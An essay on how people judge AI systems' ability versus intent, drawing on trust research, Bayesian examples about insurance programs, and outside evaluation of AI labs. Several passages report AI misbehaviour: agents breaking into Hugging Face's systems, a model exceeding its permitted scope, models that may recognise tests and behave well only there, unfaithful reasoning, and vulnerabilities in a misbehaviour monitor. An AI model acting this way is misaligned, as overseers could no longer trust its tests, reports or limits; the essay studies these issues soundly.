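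A high correlation between two judgements shows that people did not separate them in a particular case, but they may still be able to. Suppose customers rate ten brokers, each either kind and honest or cold and dishonest. Their ratings of benevolence and integrity will correlate almost perfectly, however well the customers understand the difference. If they then meet a broker who is fond of them but lies to insurers on their behalf, they may rate that broker high on benevolence and low on integrity. More generally, Mancini, Moroney and Howieson (2025), in *A general factor for trust?*, write that it is unclear whether the supposed dimensions of trust are statistically distinguishable even for people and institutions.

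### When a shared opinion makes a machine seem competent

People may have distinct ideas of ability and intent and still let their judgment of one influence their judgment of the other. One form of this is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises someone's ratings of qualities they have little evidence about. For example, a customer who likes a program's manner may overestimate its knowledge of insurance.

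*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment that may show such an effect. In 2025 the researchers asked 1,000 people in the UK to discuss a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against a position, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants then rated the model on scales from 1 to 5.

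People thought the model more competent when it shared their opinion. When it argued in favour, the correlation between people's support for the position and their rating of the model's competence was 0.23. When it argued against, the correlation was −0.20, so opponents gave the higher ratings. The correlations for trust were slightly stronger, at 0.29 and −0.24, and the pattern for warmth was similar. The researchers randomly assigned which side the model argued, so a difference in skill can't explain this.

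A shared opinion could make a model seem more competent through a halo effect, but it could also do so through a reasonable inference. Someone who is sure that space exploration is worth the money will think a model that agrees is right and one that disagrees is wrong, and being right is evidence of competence. She would be inferring ability from what she takes to be good performance, not from how much she likes the model. An effect of shared opinion therefore doesn't necessarily show that people fail to judge competence separately.

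Participants also rated a model that agreed with them as more persuasive, although a model that disagreed changed their opinions more. Their own views seem to have biased their judgment of the models' skill. However, a model has less opportunity to persuade someone who already agrees with it. People with strong opinions also tend to give slightly milder answers when asked again, which would look like persuasion by the model that disagreed.

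The results for personality count against a general halo effect, in which a model that seemed warmer would also seem more competent and trustworthy. Participants rated the extroverted model warmer than the introverted one (3.42 compared with 3.03), but they rated the two about equally for competence (3.90 and 3.82) and trust (3.42 and 3.37). Neither of the latter differences was significant.

Eder and colleagues did not measure benevolence, and warmth is a poor substitute for it. Their experiment leaves open whether people who share a model's opinions also see it as benevolent. If they do, a company could raise its assistant's questionnaire scores for both ability and intent by having it agree with each user, without making it more skilled or better intentioned.

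### Whose intent the questions are about

Even a questionnaire that separates intent from ability may not specify whose intent is being rated. Mao and colleagues' participants rated whether the assistant "has my best interests in mind". In *Show me the evidence*, a study of AI-supported fact-checking, Warren and colleagues (2026) instead used items about whether the system was "developed to act in my (or the users') best interest" and "developed with good intentions", which concern the intent of the system's makers.

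A customer who knew that the maker was honest but that its program had learned to favour expensive policies should answer the two kinds of item differently. She could agree that the maker developed the program in her interest but deny that the program acts in her interest. She might give the opposite answers about an assistant whose maker cares only about revenue but has found that satisfied users stay.

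Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, credits Warren and colleagues' scale to a 2002 questionnaire by McKnight and colleagues about trust in websites. The 2002 items named a particular site, LegalAdvice.com. For such a site, it hardly matters whether an item means the web pages or the business that runs them, because the name refers to both. But an assistant can behave in ways its maker did not intend, so researchers need to name the assistant in some items and the company in others.

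Factor analysis is unlikely to reveal the problem by itself. Most people have never had reason to think that a program and its maker want different things, so their answers about the two will probably correlate closely, like the ratings of the ten brokers. A researcher seeing this might drop one set of items as redundant, and could not then tell whether people had stopped trusting the program or its maker after a case like the honest maker's.

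## Whether ability or intent counts for more

A customer who judges an insurance program's ability and intent separately still has to combine the two judgements. If she has to choose between a capable program that serves the insurers and a less capable one that serves her, her choice depends on whether ability or intent matters more to her. Most of the evidence on which matters more comes from research on trust between people.

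### Trust between people at work

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007), Colquitt, Scott and LePine combined results from 132 samples of working adults. They sorted the questions in each study under Mayer's three factors and adjusted the correlations for measurement error, because such error makes relationships look weaker than they are.

| Factor | Correlation with trust | Weight with the other factors held constant |
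|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

A weight of 0.39 means that, with everything else in the table equal, an employee who rates her manager's ability one standard deviation higher trusts him 0.39 standard deviations more on average. The weights are smaller than the correlations because people who rate someone highly on one factor tend to rate them highly on the others. The correlations among ability, benevolence and integrity ranged from 0.62 to 0.68.

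Ability seems to win easily, with more than twice the weight of integrity. But perceived intent is benevolence and integrity taken together. If they are merged into one score in proportion to their weights, and their correlation of 0.68 is taken into account, the weight of that score is

$$\sqrt{0.26^2 + 0.15^2 + 2(0.26)(0.15)(0.68)} \approx 0.38$$

Ability counts for more than either part of intent alone, but not for more than the two parts together, whose combined weight is almost the same as that of ability.

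These weights don't show what causes trust, because many of the studies surveyed each person only once and relied on that person for every rating. The overlap between the factors also makes the weights unstable. Colquitt and colleagues think this overlap may explain why integrity had a slightly negative link with job performance in one analysis.

The averages also combine relationships that differ. Trust in leaders correlated with their integrity at 0.67, but for co-workers the correlation was only 0.13. The correlations with ability were 0.68 for leaders and 0.62 for co-workers. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and kept promises matter more to people when the other party has power over them. However, only four samples measured the integrity of co-workers, and their results varied widely.

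Whether ability or integrity counts for more may also depend on the kind of job. Before adjustment for measurement error, ability correlated with trust more strongly than integrity did in manufacturing jobs (0.64 versus 0.30), but less strongly in managerial jobs (0.41 versus 0.65). Some of these figures come from just two samples, so Colquitt and colleagues treat them only as a reason for further research.

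### Advice about risk

Researchers who study how the public responds to hazards make a similar distinction between trust in an adviser's motives, which they often call "social trust", and trust in the adviser's competence, which they call "confidence".

For *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) surveyed students in Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Their results fitted a model in which people trust those who share their values, and this trust makes a technology seem less risky and more beneficial. The model is about values, so it can't show whether competence would have mattered more.

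A later model by Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher includes both ability and intent. In this model, people base their trust in an adviser's competence on the quality of the adviser's past advice, and their trust in the adviser's motives on how far they share the adviser's values. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) tested this in *Trust in motives, trust in competence* by varying accuracy and values independently.

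Twyman and colleagues asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity, the students saw one estimate from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation. One adviser's estimates typically missed the true figure by about 5%, and the other's by about 20%. The students learned the true figure after each of the first 16 questions but not after the last 16. The researchers used those last 16 to measure whose advice the students had come to prefer.

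The students had already said whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". A short text beside each adviser's photograph showed that one adviser had given the same five answers as the student and the other the opposite answers. The adviser who shared the student's values was the accurate one for some students and the inaccurate one for others.

Both accuracy and shared values increased trust, and neither effect depended on the other. On a scale where 0.5 means equal trust in the two advisers and 1 means trust only in the better one, the students' use of the advice averaged about 0.6. The published statistics imply that accuracy raised trust by about 0.08 on this scale, and shared values by 0.03 or 0.04.

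This result doesn't establish that accuracy is twice as important as values, because it depends partly on how much the researchers varied each. One adviser's errors were four times as large as the other's, and a smaller gap would probably have had less effect. Nobody can say what difference in values would be equivalent to a fourfold difference in error. The same problem affects any experiment that compares ability with intent.

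The students' ratings also differed less between the good and the poor adviser than their behaviour did. A researcher who used only questionnaires could therefore underestimate how much an adviser's ability influences what people do.

Zheng et al., by contrast, found that in their first investment game, ability raised trust only when the receiver had also shown good character. The results probably differ because bad intent had different consequences for the trustor. A selfish receiver in the investment game kept all the profit, so his skill did not benefit the student. But an adviser who disagrees with a student about money can still give her an accurate estimate of the risk of scuba diving, because having different values doesn't necessarily give the adviser a motive to mislead her.

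### Choosing between AI systems

In *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, a series of studies with over 1,600 participants, Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021) gave people a choice between AI systems that differed in both ability and intent. They call perceived intent "warmth". According to Technion's *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, the university's account of the research, they defined it by who mainly benefits from the system, not by a friendly manner.

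One choice was between two systems that recommend car insurance. The developers of one trained it on data from 1,000 insurance plans and built it to help people like the participant. The other was a state-of-the-art neural network trained on 1,000,000 plans, but its developers built it to help insurance agents make better offers. Most participants chose the system that was meant to help them, even though it was less competent.

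This choice may be sensible. The slanted program's 10 mistakes per 100 customers cost 3,000 in total. The erratic program's mistakes cost 50 each, so it would have to make 60 of them to cost as much. A customer who knew these figures should accept a far less competent program to avoid the slanted one. But if the slanted program's mistakes cost only 60 each, she should avoid it only if the erratic program made fewer than 12 mistakes.

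However, participants in the car insurance example had little to judge competence by. They could tell at once whom each system was meant to help, but not how much training on a thousand times as many plans would improve its advice. They also had reason to doubt that a system built for agents would be good at helping customers. The experiment shows that people will give up some apparent competence for better intent, but not how much.

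*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), by contrast, suggests that ability counts for more. In its experiment, 320 people watched a video of a robot guard checking visitors' credentials and using a non-lethal device on one of three visitors. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and what participants heard or read about its social intent. Reliability affected both trust in the robot and its perceived trustworthiness, while the reported effect of stated intent was on trustworthiness.

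The difference may arise because a video can show a robot making a mistake, but a statement about its intent is only a claim. In the car insurance example, both ability and intent were claims. People may give more weight to whichever quality they have better evidence about. If so, these experiments partly measure how convincing the evidence was.

In both experiments, participants only read about or watched the systems. To find out how people weigh ability and intent in an AI assistant, researchers would need to let them use one for some time and learn from experience how good its advice was and whose interests it served.

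### Three advisers with different reasons

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, compared two ways an AI adviser can agree with a user. It can recommend the decision that her values favour, or it can argue from those values. The study is only about intent, because the advisers' ability did not vary and the dilemmas had no correct answers.

They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, measured their values with a questionnaire, and showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must decide whether to go to her friend Maya's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Suppose she values caring for people close to her more than achievement. The three advisers then reply as follows:

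| Adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her decision and her reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that she cares about Maya |
| Only her decision | Go to the party | Going shows competence and strengthens her reputation |
| Only her reasons | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending herself |

Each adviser kept the same pattern of agreement with the participant in all eight dilemmas. When asked which adviser they would want to consult, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared only their decision 29%, and the one that shared both 31%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative to their own view, argued from values they accept.

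A simpler explanation is that two of the three advisers recommended the same decision, so participants who favoured it had to divide their choices between them. Together those two advisers received 60% of the choices. The remaining 40% could have come from people who preferred the other decision, since someone's values don't always determine what she would do about a party. If sharing a user's reasons were important in itself, the adviser that shared both the reasons and the decision should have been chosen clearly more often than the one that shared only the decision, but the gap was about 2 percentage points and could easily be chance. A fourth adviser that shared neither would have helped to settle this.

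Participants then imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. They could look back at the earlier replies but did not see what the advisers would say about the new tasks. Among those who chose an adviser, preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the one that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both. But participants did not reliably prefer any one adviser for these tasks, so the shift does not show that people wanted full agreement before delegating.

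Participants could also refuse all three advisers. They did so 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both conditions used the same six tasks, while the drafting condition used different ones.

People whose values were more sharply ranked more often refused to consult an adviser or let it draft a message. For drafting, the refusal rate was 41% in the third of participants with the most sharply ranked values and 16% in the third with the least sharply ranked. These refusals don't necessarily express distrust, since someone might want to write her own advice to a friend even if she thought an adviser would do it perfectly. The choices were also hypothetical. The two parts of the study differed in more than the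 advisers' autonomy, so Park and colleagues don't attribute the change in preferences to autonomy alone.

### Why one lie can outweigh many honest answers

People may also weigh good and bad evidence differently for ability and intent. The psychologists Reeder and Brewer are associated with the idea that one success can prove skill, while one lie can prove dishonesty. Success at something hard is strong evidence of skill because unskilled people rarely achieve it, but failure is weaker evidence against skill because skilled people sometimes fail. A lie is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest people rarely lie. Telling the truth is weaker evidence of honesty, since dishonest people usually have no reason to lie and tell the truth too.

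An example with invented probabilities shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a customer at first thinks a broker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and equally likely to be honest or dishonest. She updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, which compares how probable an event would be in each case.

| What the broker does | Probability if he is skilled or honest | Probability if he is not | Her belief afterwards |
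|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 1% | 98% that he is skilled |
| Fails to solve it | 50% | 99% | 34% that he is skilled |
| Tells the truth | 99.9% | 90% | 53% that he is honest |
| Tells a lie | 0.1% | 10% | 1% that he is honest |

Solving one hard problem makes her almost certain of his skill, while one failure only makes her doubt it. With honesty, a lie changes her belief more than an honest answer does. He would have to give her 38 honest answers in a row to make her equally sure of his honesty, and a single lie after that would cut her belief in it to about 35%, below the 50% she started with.

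The argument applies only if she knows that what she saw was a lie. If she takes an honest mistake for a lie, she will lose far more trust than she should.

One success at a hard task is weaker evidence of general skill in a program than in a person, because a program can be good at car insurance and bad at travel insurance. A dishonest recommendation, however, may be stronger evidence of further dishonesty in a program. A broker who lies once may have been under unusual pressure, but a program that ranks policies by commission will do so for every customer until somebody changes it. Its maker can remove that rule overnight, though, whereas people seldom become honest that quickly.

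### Apologies, excuses and denials

This asymmetry suggests that the right way to repair trust depends on the kind of failure. A broker who apologises for a mistake admits something the customer already suspected, and he can plausibly promise to do better. But apologising for a lie confirms that he is dishonest, so a denial might serve him better if the customer believes it.

Studies of robots support part of this. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites one in which an apology helped repair trust that people had lost because they thought the robot incompetent. It also describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions during a navigation task. The robot then blamed its ability, its integrity or something outside its control, or gave no explanation. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed an outside cause and least when it blamed its integrity.

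The evidence for denial is weaker. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), robots that apologised and accepted blame regained more trust than robots that denied it, and in some conditions denial was worse than saying nothing. This may be because people had often seen the robot fail, so they had no reason to believe the denial.

Every trust repair works less well after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert, whose work *When Robots Say No* also describes, tested several repairs after repeated failures. None fully restored people's belief in the robot's integrity or brought trust back to its original level. *WSM-Aware HRI* adds that when a robot promises to do better and then breaks the promise, trust falls more sharply than after simpler repairs. A failure of ability can thus become a failure of integrity, because the robot has also broken its promise.

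Bai and Chen's result gives the maker of the slanted program a reason to mislead its customers. If the program recommends an overpriced policy, the maker will regain more trust by blaming a sudden change in insurers' prices than by admitting that the program ranks policies by commission. The most effective explanation could therefore be false, and customers who accept it will keep overpaying.

A language model's apologies can also have little to do with what it does next. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language models played a repeated game against each other in which they could cooperate or defect. In one set of 30 trials, a model made by Mistral apologised every time and said it intended to rebuild trust. Yet its explanation for offering compensation encouraged both players to choose the option that counted as defection. The model may have misread the rules, so this doesn't prove deliberate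 deception. It also doesn't show how a person would have responded, since only models took part. But it suggests that users should judge a model by what it does after an apology and give little weight to the wording.

### What changes the balance

Whether ability or intent counts for more depends largely on whether the trustee has a conflict of interest. Making a machine more capable helps the user if it is designed to serve her interests, but may harm her if it is designed to serve conflicting ones, as it would if the slanted program became better at finding policies with high commission. Zheng and colleagues' last experiment also suggests this, because a safeguard that limited what selfish receivers could keep made their ability count almost as much as generous receivers' ability.

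Familiarity with the subject matters too. In a study of electromagnetic fields, Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher found that an organisation's past performance had little influence on people's confidence in its competence, while trust in its motives had a direct influence. They suggested that people knew too little about the hazard to judge performance and relied on motives instead. When Earle and Siegrist later compared a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one, past performance counted for more with the familiar risk, as this explanation predicts. But the results for the unfamiliar risk did not exactly match those of the first study.

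The longer someone uses a machine, the more its record should also count, but only if the user finds out whether its advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about subjects such as physics and probability and let them discuss five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model, which the researchers instructed to argue for answers that were always right, always wrong or right half the time.

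When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the previously correct model 67% of the time and the previously incorrect one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. Participants tended to rely heavily on the models from the start, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. The experiment can't show whether participants came to see the incorrect model as incompetent or deceitful. It argued for wrong answers on purpose, but a participant could have attributed them to ignorance. Someone who buys insurance advice is more like the participants without feedback, because she may not learn for years whether a policy was any good.

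Autonomy affects whether people use an adviser at all, as the refusals in Park and colleagues' study show. It is less clear whether autonomy makes people give more weight to intent, because the three advisers were almost equally popular among participants who would let an adviser act for them. There is still a good reason for intent to matter more when a machine acts alone. A customer who reviews each recommendation can reject an overpriced policy, but if the program buys policies for her, she has to rely on what it favours.

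Higher stakes do not by themselves make intent more important than ability. If every policy were ten times as large, the erratic program would cost its customers 5,000 per 100 policies and the slanted one 30,000, but the erratic program would still have to make 60 mistakes per 100 policies to cost as much. A cautious customer might refuse to use either. Intent would matter more if larger policies also gave the maker a stronger incentive to exploit its customers. If each of the slanted program's mistakes then cost 4,500 instead of 3,000, the erratic program would have to make 90 mistakes per 100 policies to cost as much.

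## How to judge a system one cannot understand

Hardly any customers know how often each program errs or how much harm its mistakes cause, so they cannot calculate which one to choose. Lee and See claim that trust guides reliance in this situation, when a machine is too complex to understand fully and events are too unpredictable for a fixed procedure. Trust replaces supervision when nobody can watch the machine directly. People need trust less in a stable workplace with set procedures.

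This makes calibration, the match between trust and what a machine can do, difficult. The less a person understands a machine, the more she has to rely on trust and the less able she is to correct that trust. An engineer who has read the slanted program's code can look up how it ranks policies and hardly needs trust, while a customer who has seen only its home page needs a lot of it and could be badly wrong without ever finding out.

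People can judge how well a system works without understanding how it works. Most airline passengers couldn't explain what keeps a plane in the air, but they have good reason to expect a safe landing because of the record of past flights and the checks made by inspectors who understand planes. Someone using an AI system can similarly look to its record, its explanations, its maker's stated purpose and the findings of outside evaluators, though these resolve some doubts better than others.

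### Trustworthy and trustable automation

Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and trustable if people can judge well when to rely on it. They think design errors, poor maintenance and unforeseen conditions rule out perfectly trustworthy automation, so users will always need to know when to doubt a machine. But the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, so a designer may have to give up some performance to make a machine easier to judge.

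Suppose a complex insurance program gives 92 good recommendations in 100, and its customers can't tell which 8 are bad. A simpler program gives 85, but it follows a few visible rules, and customers can see that 10 of its 15 bad recommendations come from rules that don't fit their cases. If they replace those 10 with good policies, they end up with 95 good policies, 3 more than with the complex program. If the complex program improved to 97 good recommendations, it would be the better choice, even though customers would understand it no better.

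The case for simplicity therefore weakens as machines improve, at least where the only doubt is about ability, but it weakens less where the doubt is about aims. If a program ranks insurance policies by a short published formula of price and cover, anyone can see that commission does not affect the ranking. A complex program trained on past sales might favour policies with high commission even if none of its code mentions commission, and an improvement from 92 to 97 would not show whether it did.

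### What a good record leaves open

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 90% chance that a program always serves her, and a 10% chance that it serves her except when its maker gains from giving her bad advice. On most purchases the maker gains nothing from bad advice, so she should expect the same recommendations either way. By Bayes' rule, a hundred good recommendations on such purchases leave the probability that the program puts its maker first at 10%.

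She would learn a great deal about the program's ability from the same hundred results. If she had initially thought the program was equally likely to give good advice 99% or 90% of the time, a hundred successes in a row would make the higher rate more than 13,000 times as likely as the lower one.

Now suppose the program recommends the best policy for her when a worse one would have paid its maker far more. If it serves her, the probability of this is 0.99. If it puts its maker first, the probability is 0.2. Her belief that it puts its maker first becomes

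$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2%. A bad recommendation in the same case would have raised it to about 90%.

A real track record is rarely so one-sided, and it can be strong evidence if the customer can recognise a bad recommendation. If interests conflict in 5% of purchases, a hundred good recommendations would then cut the 10% to about 0.2%, even if she never learned which purchases involved a conflict. But an overpriced policy looks much like a fair one. If she notices only one bad recommendation in ten, a hundred that seem good to her cut the 10% to only about 7%.

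A track record also describes only one version of a system. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within its permitted scope, so a user who judged it by the earlier model could have underestimated its ability and overestimated how well it would stay within that scope.

### Trust in a specific contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that people trust an AI system to keep a particular contract, meaning any explicit or implicit commitment about what it will do. They quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. After every upgrade, he became wary of many of its functions.

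An insurance customer might trust a program to recommend policies that cover what she asked for, and also to ignore commission. A program slanted toward policies that pay higher commissions could meet the first expectation every time while failing the second, so a single rating of her trust in it would mean little.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a program because it has an elegant interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the program may be trustworthy. But her trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse.

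They propose measuring people's trust in a system, making the system better or worse at keeping the contract, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. If customers trust a program just as much after a researcher switches it from ranking by value to ranking by commission, their trust that it ignored commission was unwarranted even before the switch.

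The account fits aims less well than ability, because Jacovi and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that is *capable* of keeping the contract. The slanted program may well be capable of finding the best policy for a customer, but it doesn't recommend that policy. Jacovi and colleagues could answer that an AI has no intent of its own, and that the developer's intent is reflected in the contracts the system can keep. On that reading, a program with a fixed rule for ranking by commission is incapable of ignoring commission. That is harder to say of a model that stays within its limits in one test and exceeds them in another. For aims, the definition should probably require that the system would keep the contract even when something favours breaking it.

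### Explanations

An explanation can help even if it doesn't make a system more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time, one at random and the other more often for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets a user rely on the second model where it does well. A customer who learned that the slanted program goes wrong where commission is high could still use it for policies that pay its maker little.

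An explanation can justify trust in this way only if the user understands how the system actually reached its answer and the reasoning matches her idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but a layperson reading one about a specialist subject may not know whether its branches are sensible.

She also needs the explanation to be true to how the program made its choice. Sun distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find coherent and understandable, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually did. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide the model's faults. If the slanted program's explanation is that a policy suits a customer because it covers accidental damage, every word may be correct even though the program selected the policy for its commission. Developers now report that the reasoning a language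 model writes before it answers can omit things that influenced the answer.

Much of the older evidence suggests that added detail makes people accept a machine's advice whether or not it is good. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. In another study they cite, people trusted and relied on a system that pointed out targets more when its images were more realistic. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a medical tool whose interface could increase doctors' confidence without significantly increasing their accuracy. They also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists came to trust models without good reason, even though they understood some of the mathematics.

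But some displays do help because, unlike realistic pictures, they indicate reliability. In an experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, which Lee and See describe, the brightness of each source of information indicated how reliable it was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources.

To show that explanations improve calibration, an experiment has to vary both the explanation and the quality of the advice. Suppose people accept 70% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 50%, people have only become more accepting. If the figures become 80% and 25%, the explanations have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

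Two 2026 experiments with language models bear on this, but neither varied both whether the model gave reasons and how good its answers were. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, participants without feedback couldn't tell the always-wrong model from the always-right one, even with the arguments the models gave for their answers. Because every model gave arguments, the study can't show whether people would have done better without them. Mao and colleagues varied whether their Reddit assistant gave a reason, which had no reliable effect, but they didn't vary the quality of its analysis. This evidence gives little support to the hope that explanations will correct users' trust in language models, though it doesn't refute it.

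Sun describes methods of explanation that don't depend on the model's own account. They delete, mask or replace part of a model's input and measure how the output changes. An inspector could study an insurance program's aims the same way, by giving every policy the same commission and seeing whether the recommendations change. A customer can't do this, because she doesn't control the commission data.

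### Stated purpose

A statement of purpose is the easiest substitute to understand and also the easiest to fake. Almost any maker will say that its system is meant to serve its customers' interests. If honest and dishonest makers are equally likely to say so, a customer who thought there was a 10% chance that the maker was dishonest should still think so after reading the statement.

A customer learns more from a statement that would be expensive to make falsely. Suppose a maker promises to refund the difference whenever she finds a better policy elsewhere, and that half of honest makers would promise this but only 5% of dishonest ones would. If she could enforce the promise, it would lower her estimate of the chance that the maker is dishonest from 10% to about 1%.

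It also helps if the statement is specific enough to be proved false. "We put customers first" is compatible with nearly any ranking, but "commission plays no part in our ranking" is false of the slanted program. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models satisfy, partly so that users don't assume commitments the developer never made. But even a sincere statement describes only what the maker intended, so it would not have told users that the honest maker's program had learned to favour expensive policies.

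### What outside evaluators can vouch for

Most people will have to depend on someone else's examination of a complex system. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust in the evaluation scheme. It is justified only if both the system and the evaluation are trustworthy. An evaluation is trustworthy if only a system able to keep the contract could pass it. The user still has to judge the evaluator, but that may be easier than judging a model. She can ask who paid for the work, what the evaluators saw and whether they were free to publish.

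Evaluators can examine evidence that the public never sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a 2025 report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of its internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

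Outside testers can also find faults that a developer has missed. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its models. They found several new vulnerabilities.

Finding a fault is stronger evidence than finding none, because evaluators who find none may not have looked in the right place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) modestly describes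 outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards, which seems about right.

Tests of a model's aims can also mislead. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless if it can distinguish an evaluation from real use. In the insurance example, suppose a program that puts its maker first recognises 80% of tests and, in those, gives good advice as reliably as a program that serves the customer. A good result in a test where interests seem to conflict would then reduce the customer's doubt from 10% to about 8.5%, instead of 2%. Getting down to 2% would take nine or ten such tests, and more if a program that recognises one test tends to recognise the next.

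### The promise of embedded evaluators

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access".

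Agreeing on the terms was harder. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The worry is reasonable, but an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect to judge a model's risk.

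Ten days later, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most detailed public terms are for Apollo Research and come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

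| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Conversations mainly with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

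Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Counting completed tasks could not answer these questions, because they concern the models' aims.

Many safety researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo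 establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

The other three assessments are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

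Anthropic's arrangements vary too. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has narrower access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, although evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A customer would likewise be right to question the independence of an inspector who earned money from the insurance program's maker.

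Both companies chose their own evaluators, and both arrangements are voluntary, but a report that sets out its limits would still be much better evidence than a company's assurance. The claims it could support depend on the contract in question. If Apollo found no sign of subversion, users would have more reason to think that OpenAI's models follow OpenAI's intentions. That finding would not show whether an assistant favours hotels that pay its maker, because such an assistant would be doing what its maker intended.

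### Calibrated trust in purpose

Success rates don't measure purpose, so Lee and See's graph can't show whether someone's trust in a machine's purpose is calibrated. The erratic and slanted programs cause different harms, but even that difference is only a clue to why each one goes wrong.

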